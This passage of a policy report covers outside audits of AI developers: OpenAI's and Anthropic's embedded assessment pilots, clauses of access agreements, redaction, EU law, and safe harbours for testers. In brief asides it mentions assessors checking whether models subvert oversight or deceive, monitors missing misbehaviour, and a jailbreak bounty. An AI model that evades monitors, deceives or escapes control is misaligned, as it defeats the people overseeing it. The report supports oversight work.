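The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the passages of OpenAI's text quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The pilots have produced no results yet, so the last column lists what each assessor may be able to conclude.

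| Assessor | What OpenAI opens | What stays closed | Publication | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour | Free conversation with staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice |
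| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Much of the detailed work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire publishes findings as the work goes on | Why a model learned an unwanted behaviour |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, at first | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Whether OpenAI's tests and monitors missed misbehaviour in that run |
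| Transluce | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Other internal tests, unless OpenAI grants a request | Transluce has editorial control, but may publish nothing about internal-only models | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Each person who joins the team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

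The ban on publishing results about internal-only models excludes some of what the public most needs to know, since a developer often uses its newest model internally before anyone else can test it. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, for example, it cannot publish that finding. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about redactions there. The committee can compare the full report with the public one, so someone outside OpenAI's management will know what the public report omits.

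Under Apollo's terms, it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI confirmed it in writing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

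The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also gives the company advance notice of what its staff have told the auditor, which may make employees less willing to talk. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The November terms clearly differ from Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says the scopes are very narrow and only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

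None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers this a glaring omission and says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Slack would be especially useful for this because an auditor can find problems there that nobody thought to mention in an interview. OpenAI has an understandable reason to keep it closed, since it also contains much that is unrelated to safety, such as personal matters and commercial plans. Limiting searches to channels about training and monitoring would partly address that concern.

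OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, describes the access as deep and says it includes some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

METR will get records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is far more than a query endpoint offers, but it can use them only to answer questions about that run. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and calls the four assessors good choices, but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and does not mention Altman's stronger commitment.

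### How independent are the auditors?

All these arrangements depend on the company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to withdraw if they followed accountants' conflict-of-interest rules.

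Gyges wrote the criticism in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic cannot veto a report once METR has done the work, which answers part of the criticism. But Anthropic can still decide not to invite METR back, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

METR's ties to Anthropic did not keep it from criticising the company. It publicly rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report and questioned the wording of the August one. But METR admits that its wish to maintain relationships affected how it designed the four-company pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It has also tried to keep expectations modest, stating in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

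Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest, because an organization whose work requires access to frontier models still has a reason to keep the companies content. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, whereas pymetrics and HireVue paid for their audits. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

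Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Heavy redaction makes an analysis hard to repeat, because other researchers cannot see the figures behind it. A second team with the same access could repeat it, but in none of these cases has a company let two auditors examine the same confidential evidence and publish separate conclusions.

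### What companies open and what they keep

The cases are few, and most involve METR, Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, companies have treated the same items in similar ways:

| Treatment | Items | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opened readily, often remotely | Queries with visible reasoning; benchmark scores; answers to questionnaires; interviews with selected staff | The company chooses what it sends, and little of it helps a rival to build a model |
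| Opened mainly on site or in the company's own systems | Records of training runs; monitoring data; large collections of transcripts; internal tools | One person could copy out a lot of valuable material |
| Shown to some auditors, but usually kept from the public | Figures on computing power and training; forecasts; private versions of risk reports; results on internal-only models | Rivals could use them, and some could help malicious actors |
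| Closed even to most embedded auditors | Internal messages; free conversation with any employee | The company cannot know in advance what the auditor will find |

Raw reasoning is the most surprising item in the first row, because companies hide it from customers to make distillation harder but have repeatedly given it to evaluators they trust.

How much a company redacts seems to depend more on what the auditor is assessing than on who the auditor is. Anthropic removed little from its sabotage report in 2025, when METR was assessing whether particular models were dangerous. It removed most of the key evidence in November 2026, when METR was assessing how fast the company's research was advancing and why. A full answer to that second question would come close to telling competitors what they need to copy.

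Companies also change their minds about what has to stay secret. In late November, OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, had changed over time. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown METR confidential data that included measurements from pretraining. So a company can sincerely believe a figure would help its rivals too much to publish, even as one of them publishes something similar.

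This suggests that BankGPT's provider might well let the bank's auditor read raw reasoning through a temporary account, and that the resulting fairness report would need little redaction. An auditor who wants to know how the provider selected its training data will probably have to work at the provider's offices and leave most of the evidence there.

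## Writing the access agreement

BankGPT's auditor needs cooperation from both the bank and the provider, whose servers hold much of the evidence. If the provider does not sign the access agreement, the bank's supply contract must require the provider to help, because an auditor usually cannot enforce a promise that the provider made only to the bank.

Access agreements have no standard text. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The table outlines two versions of each main clause. The numbers of days are only examples.

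| Clause | Version that favours the company | Version that favours the auditor | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and changes | The auditor tests only the claims in an annex, and the company must approve additions | The auditor may follow any lead that bears on the claims, and reports refusals | With a closed list, problems found by chance go no further |
| Access period | 10 business days from signing | 30 business days from the first working query, plus time lost to outages | A short period favours ready-made tests over new ones |
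| Use of data | For this report only; the auditor deletes everything at the end | The auditor keeps its tests, and enough evidence to defend its figures | After deletion, nobody can settle a dispute about a number |
| Grounds for redaction | Anything the company considers confidential | Named trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker | Broad grounds can remove the finding itself |
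| Notice of redaction | The company decides whether the report mentions it | The report marks every gap and states which conclusions depend on it | Without notice, readers think they have seen all the evidence |
| Review and delay | Written approval, with no deadline | 10 business days for comments, longer only for an unfixed security flaw | An open-ended review can outlast the model |
| Disputes | The company's management decides | An outside expert decides, and the undisputed part appears meanwhile | One contested sentence can hold up a whole report |
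| Payment and conflicts | The company pays when it accepts the report; ties stay private | Fixed fee in advance; the report lists all ties | Payment on acceptance rewards mild wording |
| Exit | The company can leave at any time, and nobody may mention it | Either side can leave, and the auditor may say when and what remained open | Silent exits hide the worst cases |

### Scope, time and use of data

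Suppose the auditor, while testing for unequal treatment, notices that the assistant sometimes invents a mortgage rate. If the annex lists only fairness claims, the bank can refuse to provide the tool records that would explain the error. But an auditor who can follow every lead could occupy the bank's engineers for months. The two sides could leave part of the budget, perhaps a fifth of the queries and interview hours, unassigned for questions that arise during the audit. The auditor should also be free to publish any refusals, as Transluce is at OpenAI.

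The access period should start with the first successful query. If it starts at signing and the accounts take eight business days to set up, a period of 20 business days leaves only 12 for testing.

The definition of confidential information can restrict an auditor more than any other clause. In excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 from its contracts with outside assessors, one definition covers the assessor's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and almost everything the assessor learns about the company. The assessor may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI, and needs written approval before publishing research based on the work. An assessor who signed this wording unchanged would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report.

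The excerpts also cover the outputs of non-public models and any work product created with them. A model is non-public if the general public does not have access to it on the proposed publication date. Results from a launch candidate can therefore become easier to publish once the model is released. Developers normally never release a version without refusal training, so results from it remain confidential. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then many customers will have moved on to a newer model.

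An auditor should at least make sure the agreement doesn't treat its own tests and methods as the company's confidential information. Otherwise, it might not be allowed to reuse the fairness test it wrote for BankGPT at the next bank. The agreement should also limit what the company does with those tests, for example by banning their use in training.

Keeping evidence after the audit is harder to negotiate because transcripts may contain customers' data. The bank could store the encrypted records while the auditor keeps a hash that would reveal any change. If the bank later disputes an eight-point gap between men and women, both parties can open the records and recount.

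The excerpts permit disclosures that a law or court order requires, but an auditor who discovers a danger may want to warn a regulator before anyone orders it to. The agreement should expressly allow such warnings.

### Removing a passage and blocking a report

If the agreement lets the company redact only on narrow grounds, the company has to identify a passage and explain why, for instance, it reveals a trade secret, and the rest of the report is published. A right of approval lets the company block the whole report by not replying, because nothing can be published until it agrees.

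Suppose the audit report on BankGPT gives the filter's threshold on one page and the eight-point gap on another. A narrow ground for redaction lets the bank remove the threshold, but a right of approval lets it hold back the whole report until the auditor changes "an eight-point gap" to "some variation". The auditor may even use the milder phrase in the first draft to avoid an argument, which leaves no redaction to disclose.

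Approval also distorts the overall picture. If three of ten audits find serious problems and the companies block two of those three reports, the public sees eight reports, only one of them critical, and the apparent share of serious problems falls from 30% to 12.5%. This also hurts the seven companies with good results, because readers who know about the veto have less reason to trust a favourable report.

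METR reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic report within a few weeks, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication of the first review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the review. For the second review, published on November 5, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made.

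Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's companion assessment of research speed, so the review with the weaker right had far more redaction. This is probably because METR had seen more. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, whereas the November team had extensive confidential data. A report without redactions therefore doesn't show that the auditor was free to publish, because the auditor may have seen few secrets.

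Even a small cut to an auditor's report can remove useful evidence. In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested the worst uses of its open-weight gpt-oss models. METR had recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's risk thresholds, and its draft compared an early version of OpenAI's paper with the published one to show how OpenAI had responded. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, and its tally still shows that OpenAI adopted 8 of 17 recommendations, including 5 of the 6 most urgent. But readers lost some of the evidence of how the review had changed the paper. An auditor that wants to show its influence should ask for the right to describe such changes in general terms.

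Besides approval and redaction, a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies listed letting the auditor publish without prior approval once the model is out, and having the company promise to reproduce an independent report in its model card without redactions. The second option could suit a small auditor whose own website few people read, because the company makes the promise before it knows the result.

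### Saying what is missing

When the company removes something, the auditor should be able to say what kind of information it was and which conclusions depend on it. In BankGPT's case, the auditor could write: "The bank removed one passage about its filter settings. The passage affects the estimate of unsuitable advice but not the fairness result."

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to protect publication of the evidence as well as the conclusion. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify. If the evidence is hidden, the public has to trust a judgement for which no agreed standard exists, and others get little help in developing one. The bank's fairness result is easier to accept from an auditor's summary because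 the statistics behind it are standard. The agreement should therefore limit redactions most strictly where the methods are newest, with a rounded figure or a range preferred to a blank.

### Delay and disputes

Companies have good reason to see a draft, because they can correct mistakes and fix security flaws before attackers read about them. Brundage and colleagues support structured opportunities to correct factual errors, provided that the company cannot put undue pressure on the conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments would give AI developers time before publication to fix the problems assessors find.

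Delaying publication by several weeks protects people if the finding is a way to defeat a filter on weapons questions, but delaying the eight-point gap mainly protects the bank, since nobody can use a fairness result to attack anyone. A clause could allow extra time only for findings that would help an attacker, and let the auditor publish if the company has not replied by the deadline.

A delay can also make the system look better than it was. If the bank retrains the assistant during the review, the report might give only the new gap, two points. It should also give the original result, with the dates of both, because customers who got advice in November got it from the old version.

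The board committee that hears Transluce's disputes with OpenAI is independent of the company's executives but is still part of the organization being assessed. An outside arbitrator could instead read the disputed passage in confidence and decide. In either case, the agreement has to specify what happens while a dispute is unresolved. If the rest of the report appears on schedule, with a mark where the disputed passage is missing, the company gains little by prolonging the dispute.

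### Payment, conflicts of interest and exit

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and free model use for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR runs on donations and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not mitigate.

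Even a fixed fee can influence an auditor who hopes for another contract. If the bank pays $200,000 a year to an auditor with an annual income of $400,000, losing the bank would halve the auditor's income, even though no clause links the fee to the findings. The report should therefore give the payment, including the value of any free model use, as a share of the auditor's income. A three-year contract that the bank cannot cancel over an unwelcome result would further weaken the auditor's incentive to please the bank.

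Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Job prospects create similar conflicts, since an auditor who hopes to work for the provider may not want to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

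The exit clause needs as much care as the publication clause. If the bank can end the audit without giving a reason, it can do so as soon as the first bad result appears. METR's four-company pilot allowed a silent exit. A better clause would let the auditor publish what it established before the audit ended, under the usual redaction rules. At a minimum, the auditor should be free to say that an audit began and did not finish.

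### What the auditor offers in return

A company that gives up its veto will want evidence that the auditor can keep secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, expects assessors to demonstrate this before they receive privileged access. It also wants companies to provide only the minimum information necessary and to protect training data and model weights. These demands are reasonable, but if the company alone decides whether an auditor is secure enough, it can use that test to reject one it dislikes. The agreement should therefore name the security standard that the auditor must meet.

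METR has described its own measures in some detail:

- It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within METR. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels.
- Each non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.
- For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open.
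- Only those people can query the model or read its transcripts.

Much of the policy concerns conversation. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them against revealing names in calendar entries, which may appear on a display outside a meeting room, and against betting on public prediction markets when they have inside knowledge. It also warns against confirming that METR does not have access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. METR logs slips and near misses, and conducts security tests and audits at least once a year.

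METR described these measures as they stood on February 17, 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for querying public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Because break-ins can happen despite good security measures, the agreement should also require the auditor to report them quickly, perhaps within 24 hours, so that the company can cancel the auditor's access.

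The agreement should also cap the auditor's liability. Few nonprofits could accept unlimited damages for a leaked model, so without a cap the work would be left to large firms with good insurance. The bank's auditor can reduce both the risk and the cost by working on the bank's computers and taking away only the approved results.

Confidentiality also limits what auditors say outside their reports. METR's staff may state specific results, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no company can yet do a certain task. The rule is sensible because even a vague remark can reveal what someone has seen, but it keeps some of the best-informed people out of parts of the public debate.

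### What European authorities can demand

Regulators can sometimes get access without negotiating. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the datasets its developers used to train, validate and test it. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks. Where appropriate, the provider gives it through an API or another remote access tool, with security safeguards.

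Source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request, and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks based on data and documents, or found them insufficient. If the bank's loan officers relied on BankGPT to assess creditworthiness, an authority investigating unequal treatment would start with the datasets and tests, and ask for the code only if these were not enough.

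Article 92 covers general-purpose models such as the one BankGPT is built on. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover an endpoint that returns activations, though the article does not mention one. The request must state a purpose, reasons and a deadline, and a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

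Article 78 requires authorities to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. They must also protect trade secrets, including source code, subject to the exceptions in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. One exception covers people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

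None of these articles gives the bank's private auditor any rights, but they help in negotiations. A provider that has already built an interface for a regulator can hardly argue that building one for an auditor is impossible. The duties in Article 78 could also go into a private contract almost unchanged, except for the duty to delete, which an auditor should accept only if someone else keeps the evidence.

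### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from the other two. Regulators and courts can still require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure.

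Under the rule, a Canadian regulator investigating a complaint about an American company's mortgage assistant could ask for the assistant's code, but a Canadian law that made every foreign supplier submit its code before launch would probably break it. A government that wants routine audits is less likely to break the rule if it requires test access and records instead. An auditor can also learn more about a language model's behaviour from these than from its code. It is less clear whether model weights count as source code, because they are numbers produced by training rather than instructions someone wrote.

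The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the UK, contains a similar ban, limited to mass-market software and products containing it. The agreement explicitly allows source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts, so a provider cannot cite the ban to refuse its code to the bank's auditor. In 2023, the United States stopped supporting a source-code rule in World Trade Organization talks, to keep more freedom to regulate technology companies.

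### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to report how far they involved outside evaluators. As passed, it does not require them to hire any. The bank could copy the law's redaction rule into its access agreement. Under that rule, developers can remove trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

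SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. An auditor may be the first to discover such an incident, so the agreement should specify whom the auditor notifies and how soon. The confidentiality clause should not delay the report.

In 2026, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which pledges them to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it gave METR's team employee-like access, and OpenAI cites it for its narrower pilots. If both arrangements fulfil the pledge, it leaves almost every clause in the table open to negotiation. The accord is most useful to an auditor at the start of negotiations, because a company that has signed it cannot easily refuse to talk.

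### Testing without a contract

Many people who test AI systems have no access agreement. A journalist or academic can open an ordinary account and ask BankGPT about mortgages, but the terms of service may forbid the methods that a good test needs. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred users from extracting output automatically and from bypassing safety measures. A tester who does either can lose the account, and in principle the company could sue for breach of contract.

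Researchers in the United States face less risk of prosecution than they once did. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal court ruled that violating a website's terms of service in this way would not be a crime under the main US computer-crime law. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the same law for good-faith security research. But that policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a test for biased mortgage advice. Neither the ruling nor the policy stops a company from closing a researcher's account.

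*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would also protect testers from losing their accounts. Since companies might favour friendly researchers, the paper suggests that independent bodies, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies.

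One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. If 200 people ask for instructions for making a toxin and say they are testing the filter, the company cannot tell who is lying. Requiring testers to register beforehand solves part of this problem, but the company then knows who is testing, which is a drawback for testers who want to see what ordinary customers get. An independent body could hold the list of names and reveal a tester's name only after the company has suspended that tester's account. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours for testers who follow established practices, as long as these do not create a gap in liability. A tester who published customers' account details, for instance, should still be liable.

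The companies' own research programmes offer API credits more readily than deeper access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. At $10 per million tokens, 50,000 answers of 300 tokens each cost $150, not counting the text of the questions, so a $1,000 grant could pay for an audit the size of BankGPT's several times over. The credits would not give auditors access to raw reasoning or to a version of the model without refusals.

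Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give explicit permission to attack a system, but some require secrecy in return. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical hazards. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy makes sense for a method that could help someone build a weapon, but a researcher who only wants to know whether BankGPT treats women fairly should be wary of signing the same terms.
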